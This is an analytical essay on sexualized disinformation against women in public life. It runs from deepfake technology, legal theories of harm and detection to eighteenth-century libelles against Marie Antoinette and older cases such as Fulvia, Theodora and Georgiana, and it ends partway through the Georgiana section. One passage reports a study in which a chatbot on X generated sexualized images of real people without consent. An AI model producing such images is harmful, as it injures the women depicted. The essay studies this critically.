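# Sexualized disinformation against women in public life, from pamphlets to synthetic imagery

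## What sexualized disinformation is and how it is made

Sexualized disinformation is deliberately false sexual material, in words or images, used against someone in public life, usually a woman. In the late eighteenth century, anonymous pamphleteers invented lovers of both sexes for Marie Antoinette, the queen of France. In 2022, weeks before an election, a pornographic video that purported to show Cara Hunter, a candidate for the Northern Ireland Assembly, spread from phone to phone. Since late 2017, machine-learning software has made fake sexual images and video far easier to produce, and most current research is about those. Invented stories told only in words are much older and still circulate.

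### The terms

Sexual slander, the broadest term, means a false or unproven sexual story that people spread in any medium to damage someone's public standing. It includes old rumours whose truth nobody can now settle. Sexualized disinformation is narrower, because whoever makes it must know that it is false.

Researchers disagree about that last requirement. *Gendered disinformation as violence* (Gehrke and Amit-Danhi, 2025) collects the competing definitions. One, by the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz and colleagues, requires "falsity, malign intent, and coordination". Coordination fits state campaigns, and the European Parliament's *Women in the age of AI-enabled disinformation* (2026) describes authoritarian regimes using such material to undermine women who lead the opposition. It fits badly when one man acts on a grudge or a thousand strangers each forward a clip for fun. Gehrke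 and Amit-Danhi would drop intent and define the phenomenon by what its targets experience, since someone can share a false sexual claim in good faith and the woman is no better off. Their definition makes it hard to separate lies from mistakes or ordinary misogynist abuse, and any count based on it will be larger. It seems more workable to require deliberate falsity from whoever made the material, but not from everyone who shared it.

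Non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII, means sexual or nude images of a real person, authentic or fake, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It only partly overlaps with sexualized disinformation. A stolen nude photograph of a minister is NCII even though it contains no falsehood, and disinformation can be purely written, as in a pamphlet about a minister's imaginary lovers. Researchers also use several competing acronyms. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), an article on investigations of such abuse, lists NCIM, NCDI, NCEI and "AIG-NCII" (for AI-generated images). Differences in terminology can change what a figure means. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) counts making, sharing and threats made for money under one label, while other writers count only the making.

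A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person that someone makes or alters with AI without that person's consent. A nudifier is an app or site that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. A cheapfake is a fake made without AI, for example through ordinary editing, a false caption or a lookalike. *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) cites a video of a person burned alive that incited violence in several countries, although only its label had been changed. De Ruiter also warns that the word "cheap" is misleading, because deepfakes are no longer expensive either.

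Newspapers usually say "deepfake pornography", but many activists reject the phrase. Ding and colleagues report their objection that "pornography" falsely implies consent and legitimacy. Campaigners dropped "child pornography" for a similar reason. "Deepfake" alone is too broad because it also covers a politician's cloned voice or a harmless film joke. Some scholars still use the full phrase. The philosopher Benn (2025) needs it in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* because her definition picks out fakes that would count as pornography if they were photographs. Survey researchers sometimes keep it too, because respondents recognise it.

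### How production changed

A pamphlet required a writer, a printer and a seller. An engraving also required a skilled craftsman and more money, and nobody took it for a record of a witnessed event. Benn, drawing on many earlier writers, notes that a photograph gives viewers a sense of contact with the person in it that a drawing does not. Darkroom workers could combine two photographs into one, which gave an invented scene the credibility of a real one. This still took equipment, suitable source pictures and skill. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) places these composites in a line that runs from caricature to mass-market editing software and then to generative AI, with lower barriers at each step.

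Editing software made faking photographs much cheaper and removed the need for a darkroom, but doing it well still took skill. Crude edits of women circulated widely in the 2010s, while convincing ones remained work for specialists, as Kirkpatrick (2026) points out in *Deepfakes at face value*. Convincing video was harder still.

In late 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted videos in which software had put the faces of famous actresses onto the bodies of pornographic performers. According to de Ruiter, a neural network (a program that adjusts itself to examples) builds a representation of one person's face from a large stock of footage. A second network compares the output with real footage and rejects what looks wrong, and the first improves in response. The software was free, but Ding and colleagues describe the early models as demanding much expertise and giving uneven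 results. Some users got help from strangers on a Reddit forum about the technique, which had more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in February 2018. Many members then moved elsewhere. Realism also depended on having many good pictures of one face, according to Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography*. This helps to explain why film stars were the first targets.

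A face-swap combines one woman's face with another's body, often without the consent of either. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call the product "frankenporn", a pliable composite character who cannot consent to anything.

In the 2020s, general image models became available that anyone could download and train further to reproduce one person's likeness. Adapting a model takes some skill, but others can reuse the result, so each image takes almost no effort. The maker also no longer needs existing footage of a body, since the model generates the whole scene. Ding and colleagues cite a study that found almost 35,000 downloadable adapted models of this kind on model-sharing platforms, most of them sexual.

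Nudifiers offer similar technology through a simple page or app, where the user supplies one photograph and waits a few minutes. An early app from 2019, now defunct, could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women. The trade has grown since. The analysis firm Graphika, whose figures Ding and colleagues quote, counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. One estimate puts the money involved at about $36 million, which is small by the standards of the technology industry.

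Where a social platform has built an image-making chatbot into its public threads, a user can now make and publish a sexualized fake with one reply, often beneath a picture that is already there. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) describe the older procedure as four separate steps: finding a tool, finding a picture, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere else. They sampled about two million public conversations with the chatbot on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Roughly 50,000 of these produced an image they could examine, and in about 3 per cent of those the chatbot had made a sexualized picture of a real person without consent. Politicians were among the targets. Most requests were for a more revealing version of an existing picture, not complete nudity. The 3 per cent figure probably doesn't reflect the worst weeks, because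 sampling began after the outcry of January 2026, when X had already restricted the feature to paying users.

Greater realism may have mattered least of these changes. The clumsy fakes of 2017 already distressed the women in them, and false captions have always convinced people who want to believe them. Fakes now take less money and skill to make and, above all, fewer pictures, so more women can be targeted. A town council candidate with only one campaign portrait online can now be a target.

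### Two accounts of the harm

On the first account, the fake does harm by deceiving its audience. People who believe it think less of the woman, and some vote accordingly. Kirkpatrick's review of the literature adds a slower effect, in which viewers stop trusting genuine recordings as fakes multiply. This deception account dominated the early debate on deepfakes, which concentrated on elections and false news. It explains a good deal about sexual slander, including why slanderers bother with plausible detail.

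The concept of disinformation does not easily cover a fake that nobody believes. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that the central harm lies in making and circulating a sexual depiction of a woman against her will, and that this harm remains even when everyone knows the picture is false. Mahr calls this "visual coercion", in which the maker shows the woman, and everyone watching, that he can make her appear however he likes. The argument builds on de Ruiter, the philosopher Carl Öhman and legal research into image-based sexual abuse. Mahr interprets the harm rather than measuring it, and the claims about makers' motives rest on a limited number of documented cases.

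For *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Labelling a sexual deepfake as fictional did not make respondents think it less wrong, although the same label did soften their view of non-sexual deepfakes. This roughly fits the idea that people treat the depiction itself as the offence. The survey does not show how much a labelled fake hurts the woman depicted or how it affects her career.

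A reputation can suffer without anyone being deceived, which complicates both accounts. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025), a study of civil liability, discusses what it calls known fakes, which a reasonable viewer recognises as false and which often target women politicians. It cites an old psychological experiment in which saying that a girl did *not* slap her little brother damaged her reputation about as much as saying that she did. The experiment used sentences, not pictures, so it is only suggestive. Still, a voter who knows that a video is fake may go on associating the candidate with it.

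Those who think the depiction itself is what makes a deepfake wrong also disagree with one another. De Ruiter thinks the wrong still depends partly on whether the deepfake deceives viewers, along with what its maker intended and, most distinctively, whether the person shown would object. Benn relies on consent alone. She argues that defamation cannot be the basic wrong, because a fake that shows a child as a victim of abuse plainly wrongs the child but gives nobody reason to think worse of them. She also rules out privacy, since a fake made from a public photograph intrudes on nothing. *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*, an article carried by BOOM, goes further and argues that talk of violated privacy may feed the fantasy that a nudifier gives access to the real body. Keren-Paz takes the opposite view, arguing that if the subject of a claim is private, every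 claim about it is private, whether true or false, just as all variants of a private gene are private.

Öhman describes a harder case, in which a man makes a sexual deepfake that nobody else can ever see and that its subject can never discover. Öhman thinks most people feel that he has done something wrong, but then it is hard to say why a sexual daydream about the same woman is innocent. One answer, in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, an article on simulated persons, is that a simulation, unlike a daydream, exists outside the user's mind as something he can interact with. Kirkpatrick answers that people have authority over the use of their own likeness, and that the maker usurps it. He admits that some readers will not share this intuition and that argument may not move them. Disinformation is by definition something people circulate, so the case matters here mainly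 for whether the law should cover making a fake as well as sharing it.

Kirkpatrick also argues that a secret fake would wrong a rich and powerful man too, so women's subordination cannot fully explain why it is wrong, though it may explain why the practice is so much worse for women. That seems right, and it is compatible with Mahr's main point about public life. Pawelec (2022), in *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)*, makes the related claim that sexual deepfakes made without consent are a form of hate speech and threaten democracy even when their makers have no political aim.

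### Why the choice matters for detection and for law

A reliable detector and a clear label would mostly solve the problem if the harm comes from deception, but a label changes little if the harm comes from the depiction itself. Mahr objects that a detector can establish that an image is synthetic but not whether the person in it agreed, and a genuine photograph leaked by a former partner would pass the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that identifying intimate content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm. Detection is still useful in either case, for instance to help a woman rebut a story quickly, but if the depiction is the harm, she mainly needs the image removed, or tools that will not generate it at all.

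What a victim has to prove in court depends on whether the harm is treated as deception. Defamation, the publication of a falsehood that damages a reputation, treats it that way, so a defendant may answer that a disclaimer or an obvious joke meant nobody was misled. George (2024) thinks defamation claims can survive this defense because a deepfake resembles its subject so exactly that knowing it is fake does little to undo the damage. Keren-Paz prefers a privacy claim, because a defamation suit can force the woman to litigate whether the sexual allegation is true, which is the subject she wants closed. In Britain, a privacy claimant also has longer to sue and a better chance of an early injunction. Kugler and Pace argue that US bans on sexual deepfakes should receive the same constitutional treatment as bans on sharing real intimate images, and that defamation law would protect victims less.

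A criminal offence can also be defined by either the maker's purpose or the subject's consent. Under an intent test, prosecutors must prove what the maker was trying to achieve. In early 2025 the British government replaced that approach with one based on consent, a change the New Statesman (2025) called a victory for campaigners.

### Four questions for the evidence

Counts are the best evidence of who is targeted, though they cover only the sites that somebody searched. Of the 26 members of the US Congress whom the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found on deepfake sites in 2024, 25 were women. Experiments are needed to learn who believes the material, because archives preserve what printers sold and what the police seized, but much more rarely what readers thought of it. Who withdraws from public life is harder to establish. Case reports can show that a woman left and the reasons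 she gave, and surveys can show how many others have considered leaving, but both will usually miss a woman who never stood for office because of what she saw happen to someone else. As for what can be stopped, detection tests measure whether software recognises a fake under known conditions, and legal records show what prosecutors and regulators attempted. Learning whether a law reduced the number of fakes requires an estimate of how many there would have been without it.

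## Archives: the pamphlets against Marie Antoinette

In eighteenth-century France, a libelle was a short defamatory pamphlet or book about a public figure, and it did not have to be about sex. Burrows (2003), in *The innocence of Jacques-Pierre Brissot*, notes that people at the time used the word for almost any printed attack on the government or its ministers. Darnton (2007), in *The Devil in the Holy Water*, uses it more narrowly, for scandalous attacks on the private lives of public figures. Counts of libelles therefore depend on which sense a historian uses, and even the narrow sense includes many books that have nothing to do with Marie Antoinette.

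Some libelles were poems of a few pages, and others were full-length biographies. Writers built them out of anecdotes, which then meant paragraph-long items of supposedly secret history, and freely stole these from one another. They liked a story to contain some truth. *Le Gazetier cuirassé* ("The Armour-Plated Gazetteer"), a collection of court scandal from 1771, disguises its victims' names and has teasing footnotes, one of which reads, in full, "Half of this article is true."

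Much of the material began as talk. The French government did not let newspapers report on court affairs, so people relied on gossip. In *An Early Information Society* (2000), an address to the American Historical Association, Darnton traced a 1773 story about Madame du Barry, the mistress of Louis XV. Courtiers repeated a vulgar remark she had supposedly made to the king when his coffee boiled over. Parisians passed it on, copyists put it into a handwritten newsletter, and an author finally printed it in a bestselling libelle about her life. A historian who looks only for pamphlets about the queen will therefore miss the talk that came before them.

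### Writers and money

Many of the most notorious pamphleteers lived in London, where the French police had no authority. Charles Théveneau de Morande, who wrote *Le Gazetier cuirassé*, was a former cavalryman who had fled the Paris police in 1770. The marquis de Pelleport, a nobleman discharged from two regiments, left his wife and children in 1783 to seek his fortune there. David Boissière, a bookseller in St James's Street, hired French refugees to write sexual scandal in the hope that the court or the victims would pay him not to sell it. Burrows, in *Blackmail, Scandal and Revolution* (2006), traced sixteen of the London writers. They included debtors, criminals, some successful authors and more women than one might expect, and almost none became radicals after 1789. This counts against Darnton's early view, which he has since moved away from, that the libelle writers were failed men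 of letters whose resentment made them revolutionaries.

The money came from court factions, readers and blackmail. Payments from factions are the hardest to trace, because courtiers who paid for slander had every reason to leave no record. Factions had a clear motive to attack Marie Antoinette, who arrived from Vienna in 1770, aged fourteen, to marry the heir to the throne and seal an alliance with Austria, France's old enemy. Courtiers who disliked the alliance spread rumours about her almost from the start, according to a review of two books about her in The New York Review of Books. Burrows finds that the London writers had ties to court factions, and he reads most of the libelles that did reach French readers before 1789 as part of quarrels between ministers.

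Sales are better documented. *Le Gazetier cuirassé* went through at least five editions and ranked fifty-third among 720 titles in Darnton's sample of booksellers' demand for illegal books. *To Curse and Fume*, a review of his work in The Nation, notes that five of the top twelve titles on his list were libelles.

Morande then found that he could earn more by not publishing. In 1774 he announced a book about du Barry's early life as a courtesan. After several attempts to stop him failed, the French government sent the playwright Beaumarchais to London, where he bought Morande's silence for 32,000 livres and an annuity of 4,000. For comparison, Burrows describes a 1783 contract in which an investor promised 15,000 livres to fund a new literary journal and society in London, including the rent of a house.

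### What they alleged: the *Essais historiques*

The stories about the queen varied little. They claimed that her husband, Louis XVI, was impotent, that she took lovers of both sexes, including the king's younger brother, the comte d'Artois, and that the heir to the throne was probably not the king's son. The stories had some basis, since the couple did not consummate their marriage for seven years, but the rest is false or unproven. History News Network's *Libelled or a libertine?* reports that Burrows told the press there was no evidence she had any lovers. Other historians think that she and the Swedish count Axel von Fersen were lovers, though he hardly figures in the accusations that did her the most damage.

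The *Essais historiques sur la vie de Marie-Antoinette* ("Historical Essays on the Life of Marie Antoinette") shows how an author put such material to political use. It came out anonymously in 1783, and the royal censors suppressed it at once. The translated extract in the Center for History and New Media's *Historical Essays on the Life of Marie–Antoinette, of Austria* comes from an edition dated 1789. Its author begins by comparing the queen with du Barry. Both women, he writes, slept with whomever they liked and made fools of their kings, and the main difference is that du Barry wanted the publicity while the queen attracted it through carelessness. The comparison made his case easier because readers already knew du Barry's story from the bestseller about her, and she really had been a courtesan.

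According to the pamphlet, the duc de Choiseul, Louis XV's chief minister, had arranged the Austrian marriage to protect himself against du Barry, and the new bride came to France with orders from her mother, the Austrian empress, to become pregnant. When her husband's efforts failed, "a lover was then necessary", and he had to be handsome and kind. On this account, the queen's adultery was Austrian policy. In a hereditary monarchy, it also put the next king's right to the throne in doubt, so a story about her adultery could serve as an attack on the state. Although the pamphlet is presented as an inside history, it dates her arrival to 1768, two years too early.

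### Buying silence

French ministers took the libelles seriously enough to send a series of agents to London. The fullest account of these missions is a libelle, *Le Diable dans un bénitier* ("The Devil in the Holy Water"), which Pelleport published in 1783 to mock the agents. Darnton says police and foreign ministry files confirm nearly every detail of the larger story. French officers first tried to kidnap Morande, and a London crowd attacked them. Louis Goezman, a former judge who called himself the baron de Thurne, paid 17,400 livres for what the seller said was the whole edition of *Les Amours de Charlot et Toinette*, an obscene poem about the queen and Artois. A third agent, who posed as an umbrella merchant, planned to bribe members of Parliament to outlaw libel against foreigners such as the queen. The navy minister heard the plan and sent him to the Bastille.

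In 1783 a police inspector, Receveur, made the next attempt to stop several works, including one called *La naissance du dauphin dévoilée* ("The Birth of the Dauphin Unveiled"). Pelleport negotiated with him while pretending to be only a go-between. In Pelleport's book the inspector offers 150 louis, the hidden author wants 175, and the deal fails over the difference. Burrows, working from the diplomatic files, found that Receveur had authority to pay 350 and that Pelleport demanded 700, or about 16,800 livres. The smaller gap in the book makes the inspector look sillier and the author less greedy. Fearing a kidnapping, Pelleport then handed out a broadside headed *An alarme-bell against French spies* that warned Londoners about carriages built to carry off victims and advertised two more libelles. Receveur decided his life was in danger and went home.

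The other exiles in London learned from each payment how much a threat was worth. A threat cost almost nothing to make, because the blackmailer did not need to have printed or even written the book, and ministers sometimes paid to suppress works that did not exist. Ministers also could not check that they had bought every copy. Under a modern takedown duty, a platform must at least remove material without being paid, whereas the crown was paying the people who made it. Paying did work on Morande, whose annuity depended on his good behaviour and who spent the next two decades informing on his old colleagues, but it did not discourage others from taking his place.

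The middlemen also had reasons to keep the trade going. Goezman soon reported that more books were in press and asked for more money, and Burrows thinks Goezman was almost certainly working with Boissière. In Paris, Pierre Goupil, the police inspector responsible for the book trade, ran his own traffic in libelles. According to *Slander or the paradoxes of freedom of speech* (Lilti, 2010), he oversaw the editing of the texts, warned his superiors that they were dangerous, and then got them to buy the copies at great cost.

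From about 1783 ministers paid the authors less often and more often ignored or prosecuted them. In July 1784, after Morande sent them proofs corrected in Pelleport's handwriting, the police lured Pelleport across the Channel and arrested him. The next day they arrested his friend Jacques-Pierre Brissot, whom Morande had also accused. They kept Pelleport in the Bastille for more than four years but released Brissot in September, after his interrogator decided that he was innocent. Burrows agrees that Brissot wrote no libelles, but thinks he probably helped to ship copies of Pelleport's book.

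### The necklace

The scandal that hurt the queen most before the Revolution began with a fraud. Two Paris jewellers had made a diamond necklace meant for du Barry, priced at about two million livres, and Marie Antoinette had refused it. Jeanne de La Motte, a swindler, persuaded the cardinal de Rohan, who was out of favour at court, that she was a close friend of the queen. She gave him warm letters forged by an accomplice in the queen's name. In August 1784 she arranged a night-time meeting in the gardens of Versailles, where a prostitute who looked like the queen spoke to him kindly. Such a lookalike would now count as a cheapfake. Early the next year Rohan bought the necklace on credit, believing he was acting for the queen, and La Motte had the stones sold in Paris and London.

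Rather than deal with Rohan quietly, the king had him arrested at Versailles in August 1785, and the Parlement of Paris, the city's high court, tried him amid enormous publicity. In May 1786 it acquitted him and sentenced La Motte to whipping, branding and life in prison. The court found nothing against the queen, but many people took Rohan's acquittal to mean that she had done something wrong, and she almost stopped appearing in public. Much of the damage to her reputation therefore came from an open trial about money in which she was the injured party. Any estimate of how much the libelles contributed to her unpopularity in 1789 has to separate their effect from the trial's.

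La Motte escaped to London and in 1789 published a memoir claiming to have been the queen's lover. History News Network treats her as the source of the stories about the queen and women, but the *Essais historiques* also mentions "men, women" among the queen's pleasures. Much of the argument about the libelles depends on when passages like this were written. This one predates La Motte's memoir if it appeared in the 1783 edition, but may not if it was added in 1789.

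### Did the pamphlets undo the monarchy?

Darnton, Lynn Hunt and Sarah Maza have all argued that scandalous writing helped to destroy the monarchy's legitimacy. Hunt concentrated on pornography about the queen, and Maza on the briefs that lawyers published in notorious court cases, including the necklace affair. Their general argument is roughly that the French kings' claim to rule by divine right required some awe, which illegal books wore away. From the 1770s a large public was buying these books, many of them libelles that portrayed a king as an impotent husband or an old man ruled by his mistress. No single story had to convince anyone, because the contempt built up over years. When the crown ran short of money in the late 1780s and needed its subjects' loyalty, it had less loyalty to draw on.

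In 2002 the historian Vivian Gruder named this the "pornographic" interpretation of the French Revolution and doubted that forbidden books had played so large a part. Burrows's 2006 book contains the most detailed challenge. He looked at how many copies of the libelles against the queen survive in libraries, reasoning that a pamphlet with thousands of buyers should have left more. He also looked at where the sets in French archives came from, because a pamphlet from a police store is evidence of what the police intercepted and may never have had a reader. Royal agents had bought up and destroyed whole editions but kept some copies in a secret store in the Bastille. When a crowd stormed the fortress on 14 July 1789, the store was discovered and printers could reissue the texts openly. Burrows hypothesizes that pamphlets against the queen hardly circulated in France before that summer, in which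 case they cannot have caused the crisis of 1789.

The Center for History and New Media, however, estimates that as many as 20,000 copies of the *Essais historiques* may have been in circulation by 1789, after several secret reprints. If 20,000 copies were in French hands before July, Burrows is wrong about the most famous title. But the Center does not explain where the number comes from, and "by 1789" leaves unclear whether the copies circulated before July. Some may also have been sitting in a warehouse or a police store. Burrows's evidence has weaknesses too. People are more likely to burn or hide obscene pamphlets than sermons, so a low survival rate does not prove that few copies were sold. His evidence also concerns only print, but in a news report carried by KSL he said that rumours started to circulate among the people only after copies turned up in the Bastille. That is hard to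 reconcile with what Darnton showed about gossip and handwritten newsletters.

Darnton has mostly responded to his critics by refining his claims, and his view of the attacks on the queen is now close to Burrows's. A reviewer of Darnton's 2010 book, also called *The Devil in the Holy Water*, notes in The New York Review of Books that the police had kept the worst attacks on her off the market until the Revolution. Darnton, quoted in the National Post, dates the "avalanche of defamation" against her to the years between 1789 and her death in 1793, when she was the subject of about 150 books. Burrows therefore seems to have the better case on the narrower question of whether pornography about Marie Antoinette helped to start the Revolution.

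Historians still disagree about the libelles as a whole, especially those about Louis XV, which undoubtedly sold well. Darnton notes in a footnote that some of the most widely read attacks on Louis XV appeared only after his death in 1774. Their readers might have thought better of the much duller Louis XVI by comparison. Lilti finds Darnton's later claims about the libelles' political effect cautious and somewhat hypothetical. He adds that the English press slandered public figures far more freely, yet the English became strongly attached to their royal family. Hunt, in *A Touchy Lot* (2010), asks how much the stories of lesbianism and scheming about Hillary Clinton differ from those about Marie Antoinette. If other governments survive the same slander, something else must explain why the French monarchy fell.

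Burrows thinks the libelles mattered mainly because of how the crown pursued them. Kidnapping plots and secret imprisonment confirmed for readers in both countries that France was a despotism, and Pelleport wrote a whole humorous book about the pursuit. The New York Review's critic of Darnton also suspects that the pursuit did more damage than the stories. That is plausible, though nobody has measured the effect of the pursuit any better than the effect of the stories.

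### After the Bastille

After the old censorship ended, the libelles changed in both number and tone. Before 1789, authors wrote for worldly readers who enjoyed riddles and knew some Latin. The revolutionary authors wrote for ordinary Parisians, and Darnton finds only denunciation in their work, with no jokes or puzzles. Some of them drew on the crown's own papers. Pierre Manuel, a minor writer who had taken over supervising the book trade for the new city government, published scandal from the police archives under his own name and presented it as a patriotic duty.

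In October 1793, nine months after her husband's execution, Marie Antoinette stood trial before the Revolutionary Tribunal. The three main charges were that she had squandered public money, passed French war plans to the enemy and stirred up civil war. The public prosecutor ended his opening statement by accusing her of incest. He called her a new Agrippina, after the emperor Nero's mother, and said that she had abused her eight-year-old son. Jacques Hébert, a radical journalist and city official, pressed the charge as a witness. The authorities had kept the boy away from his mother for three months and questioned him repeatedly until he signed a statement against her. When the court demanded an answer, she refused, saying that it was against nature for a mother to reply to such a charge.

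The prosecution did not need this charge to convict her. She really had sent French campaign plans to the Austrians, and as a former queen in a republic at war she had little chance of acquittal. The charge added a picture of a woman so unnatural that killing her would cleanse the country, which is close to how The New York Review's critic explains the execution. The prosecutor's language follows the pamphlets closely. He could rely on a public that had been reading for four years that the queen was capable of anything, and he could say in a courtroom what authors had earlier had to print abroad. The influence of sexual slander on a public act is much easier to see here than in 1789, though it shaped the state's justification for her death more than the decision to kill her.

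### What readers made of it

The police kept files on the libelles because they feared them, so historians who work from those files tend to conclude that the libelles were frightening. Lilti worries that the libelles and the police files form a closed circle. The London authors wrote about the police, the police wrote about the authors, and both had an interest in making the trade look dangerous. Darnton similarly warned in his 2000 address that spies' reports sometimes reveal more about the police than about the people they watched.

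Very few readers left a record of what they thought. Voltaire denounced *Le Gazetier cuirassé* as satanic, but its author had mocked him in it. Darnton owns a copy of Pelleport's satire in which an eighteenth-century reader wrote a key to the disguised names, getting most of them right but mistaking the armour-plated gazetteer for Beaumarchais. The key doesn't show whether the reader thought any less of the king afterwards.

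The nearest thing to a survey of opinion is the *cahiers*, the lists of grievances that communities all over France drew up in 1789 for the Estates General, the national assembly that the king had summoned. According to the same critic of Darnton, the communities competed in expressing devotion to the crown. This counts against the view that libelles had already destroyed respect for the monarchy, but it is weak evidence about Marie Antoinette, because people asking a king for help were unlikely to repeat what they had heard about his wife.

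## Archives: sexual slander of other public women, from Rome to 1917

Marie Antoinette was an unusual target, since few slandered women have lost a throne in a revolution. Five other cases, spread over nearly two thousand years, allow some comparison: Fulvia, a Roman politician's wife who raised an army; Theodora, a Byzantine empress; Georgiana, Duchess of Devonshire, who canvassed for votes in a British election; Victoria Woodhull, the first woman to run for president of the United States; and Alexandra, the last Russian empress. Historians can usually establish who attacked each woman and in what medium, but they have much more trouble finding out how far the material travelled and whether it changed anything.

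### Fulvia and the siege of Perusia

Fulvia married three leading Roman politicians, the last of them Mark Antony. The orator Cicero, who was trying to turn the Senate against Antony, attacked him partly through her. In the second of his *Philippics*, written in 44 BC, he hinted that she had slept with Antony while still married to her first husband. He also accused Antony's household of selling a forged decree that returned territory to a foreign king, and he set the deal in Fulvia's private rooms. According to Feminae Romanae's *Marcus Tullius Cicero, Philippica II (excerpts)*, this made her sound like a Greek prostitute selling her favours. One of Cicero's letters suggests that she did broker such deals, so he had taken a plausible charge of corruption and made it sexual.

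Three years later she and Antony's brother Lucius raised troops against Octavian, Julius Caesar's heir and the future emperor Augustus. Octavian trapped Lucius in Perusia, now Perugia, in the winter of 41 to 40 BC. Slingers on both sides shot lead bullets about the size of hazelnuts, some with messages cut into the moulds. According to their inscriptions, one bullet is looking for Fulvia's clitoris and another for Octavian's backside. Fulvia's biographer Celia Schultz, writing for Zeringue (2021) in *Celia E. Schultz's "Fulvia"*, puts her more than 100 miles away, trying to enlist more troops. History of Information's *Humorous Inscriptions on Lead Sling-Bolts* places her inside the town, which seems to be a mistake. Schultz thinks the insults helped Octavian, because his men would feel less threatened by an army if they thought a woman led it.

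*Sling bullets*, from the University of Ottawa's Museum of Classical Antiquities, gives a sling bullet's maximum range as about 350 metres. Nobody recorded reading one. The bullets are good evidence that Octavian's soldiers, or the officers who ordered the moulds, expected everyone to know Fulvia's name, but not that the jokes had an effect, since hunger decided the siege.

The other famous attack is a six-line poem in which Octavian explains why he went to war. Antony is sleeping with a woman called Glaphyra, so Fulvia demands that Octavian sleep with her in return or else fight, and he chooses to fight. The poem survives only because Martial quoted it in his eleventh book of epigrams, which Kay (1985), in *Martial Book XI*, dates to December 96, some 135 years after the siege. Martial had a reason to call it the emperor's work, because he wanted a respectable precedent for his own obscene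 verse. Kay accepts the attribution, as did the Latinist D. R. Shackleton Bailey, whose notes Pearse summarises in *Augustus' own reason for attacking Anthony, and an 18th century forgery*. Shackleton Bailey thought the lines probably came from a collection of Augustus's epigrams, which the emperor may not have published himself. *Check Those References*, a short paper on Martial's book, concludes only that the poem, if authentic, would have advertised the young Octavian's virility and good taste. The poem is probably authentic, but nobody knows who read it during the war.

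Fulvia fled to Greece after the defeat and died there in 40 BC. Within months, Antony and Octavian blamed the war on her and made peace, and Antony married Octavian's sister Octavia. *Fulvia* (2022), a review of Schultz's biography, notes that ancient writers praised Octavia for recruiting troops for Antony but condemned Fulvia for doing the same. Years of insults may have made Fulvia an easier scapegoat, but the two men would have found a dead woman convenient to blame anyway.

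### Theodora and a book that few could read

Theodora's father trained bears for the circus in Constantinople, and she worked as an actress before she married the future emperor Justinian. Procopius, a lawyer who had served as secretary to Justinian's leading general, wrote an official work praising the emperor's buildings, but he attacked Theodora in his *Secret History*. He claims there that she worked as a prostitute, had geese peck grain from her body in a stage act, and wore out dozens of lovers in a night. Icks (2020), in *Agrippina, Theodora and Fredegund as Evil Empresses in the Historiographic Tradition*, points out that Procopius made no sexual accusations about her conduct as empress. He may not have needed any, since ancient readers tended to think that character never changed.

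Procopius probably wrote the book in the years just after Theodora died in 548. Justinian was still alive, and Procopius could have been killed for publishing it. He may have planned to add the material to his history of Justinian's wars once the emperor died, but Justinian outlived him. Icks supposes that copies circulated quietly among opponents of the regime, but says there is no way to tell how many people read them. The earliest surviving mention is in the Suda, a tenth-century Byzantine encyclopedia.

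The first printed edition of Procopius's *Secret History* appeared in Lyon in 1623, after a copy was found in the Vatican Library. According to Marsh's Library's *Procopii Caesariensis V.I. Anekdota. Arcana Historia*, it caused a sensation across Europe, but only among the educated, because the text was in Greek and Latin. Even they missed some of the worst passages, because the editor had cut parts of the chapter on Theodora's sexual habits.

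The *Secret History* cannot have hurt Theodora while she lived, and her family kept its position after her death. The London Review of Books' *Theodora* recounts that Justinian mourned her deeply and never remarried, and that her niece married the next emperor. Procopius kept the manuscript hidden, so it hardly counts as sexual slander before its publication in 1623. It has done more harm since then. Modern biographers of Theodora distrust Procopius but have to use him, because so little else describes her early life.

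Scholars also disagree about how the few early readers would have taken the *Secret History*. Smarthistory's *Empress Theodora* stresses that rhetoric teachers trained pupils to praise and attack the same person equally well, so educated Byzantines would have recognised the book as invective and known what to expect. *The Demon and the Prostitute* (2026) emphasises how hard Procopius worked to make his narrator seem reliable. That effort would have been wasted if he expected everyone to treat the stories as an exercise. He may have wanted later readers, who did not know the court, to believe him. No early reader left a reaction that could settle the question.

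### Georgiana and the butcher

Print shops in eighteenth-century London sold political satire to the public, so a slanderer could make money without a patron or a victim to blackmail. In the 1784 general election Georgiana, Duchess of Devonshire, canvassed the shopkeepers of Westminster for Charles James Fox, a leader of the Whig party. Other ladies of rank did too, but she was the most famous, and opponents accused her of trading kisses for votes.

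On 12 April, while polling was still open, the publisher Elizabeth Darchery issued an etching in which the duchess throws her arms around a fat butcher and kisses him. Its title, *The Devonshire, or most approved method of securing votes*, makes the accusation plain. Museums credit it to the caricaturist Thomas Rowlandson, though the Morgan Library & Museum is more cautious, noting that the attribution comes from the British Museum's catalogue. The Morgan's copy is a reissue by another publisher, William Humphrey, who took over the plate and had Darchery's name and address replaced with his own. The Wellcome Collection has a copy that bears Humphrey's name but keeps the date of 12 April, so the date on a surviving print does not show when someone bought it.

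No sales figures survive, but Humphrey presumably reissued the plate because he expected to sell more copies. The reissue is better evidence of demand than any we have for Fulvia or Theodora. The Wellcome also describes the etching as one of a number on the same subject. The newspapers attacked her too, so people outside the print shops knew the story.

Georgiana denied the kisses. The Victorian historian Earl Stanhope, quoted in Regency History's *Bribery and kisses*, wrote that the butcher's kiss "is said to be unquestionable", an odd phrase that names no witness. Nobody can now show whether she kissed anyone.

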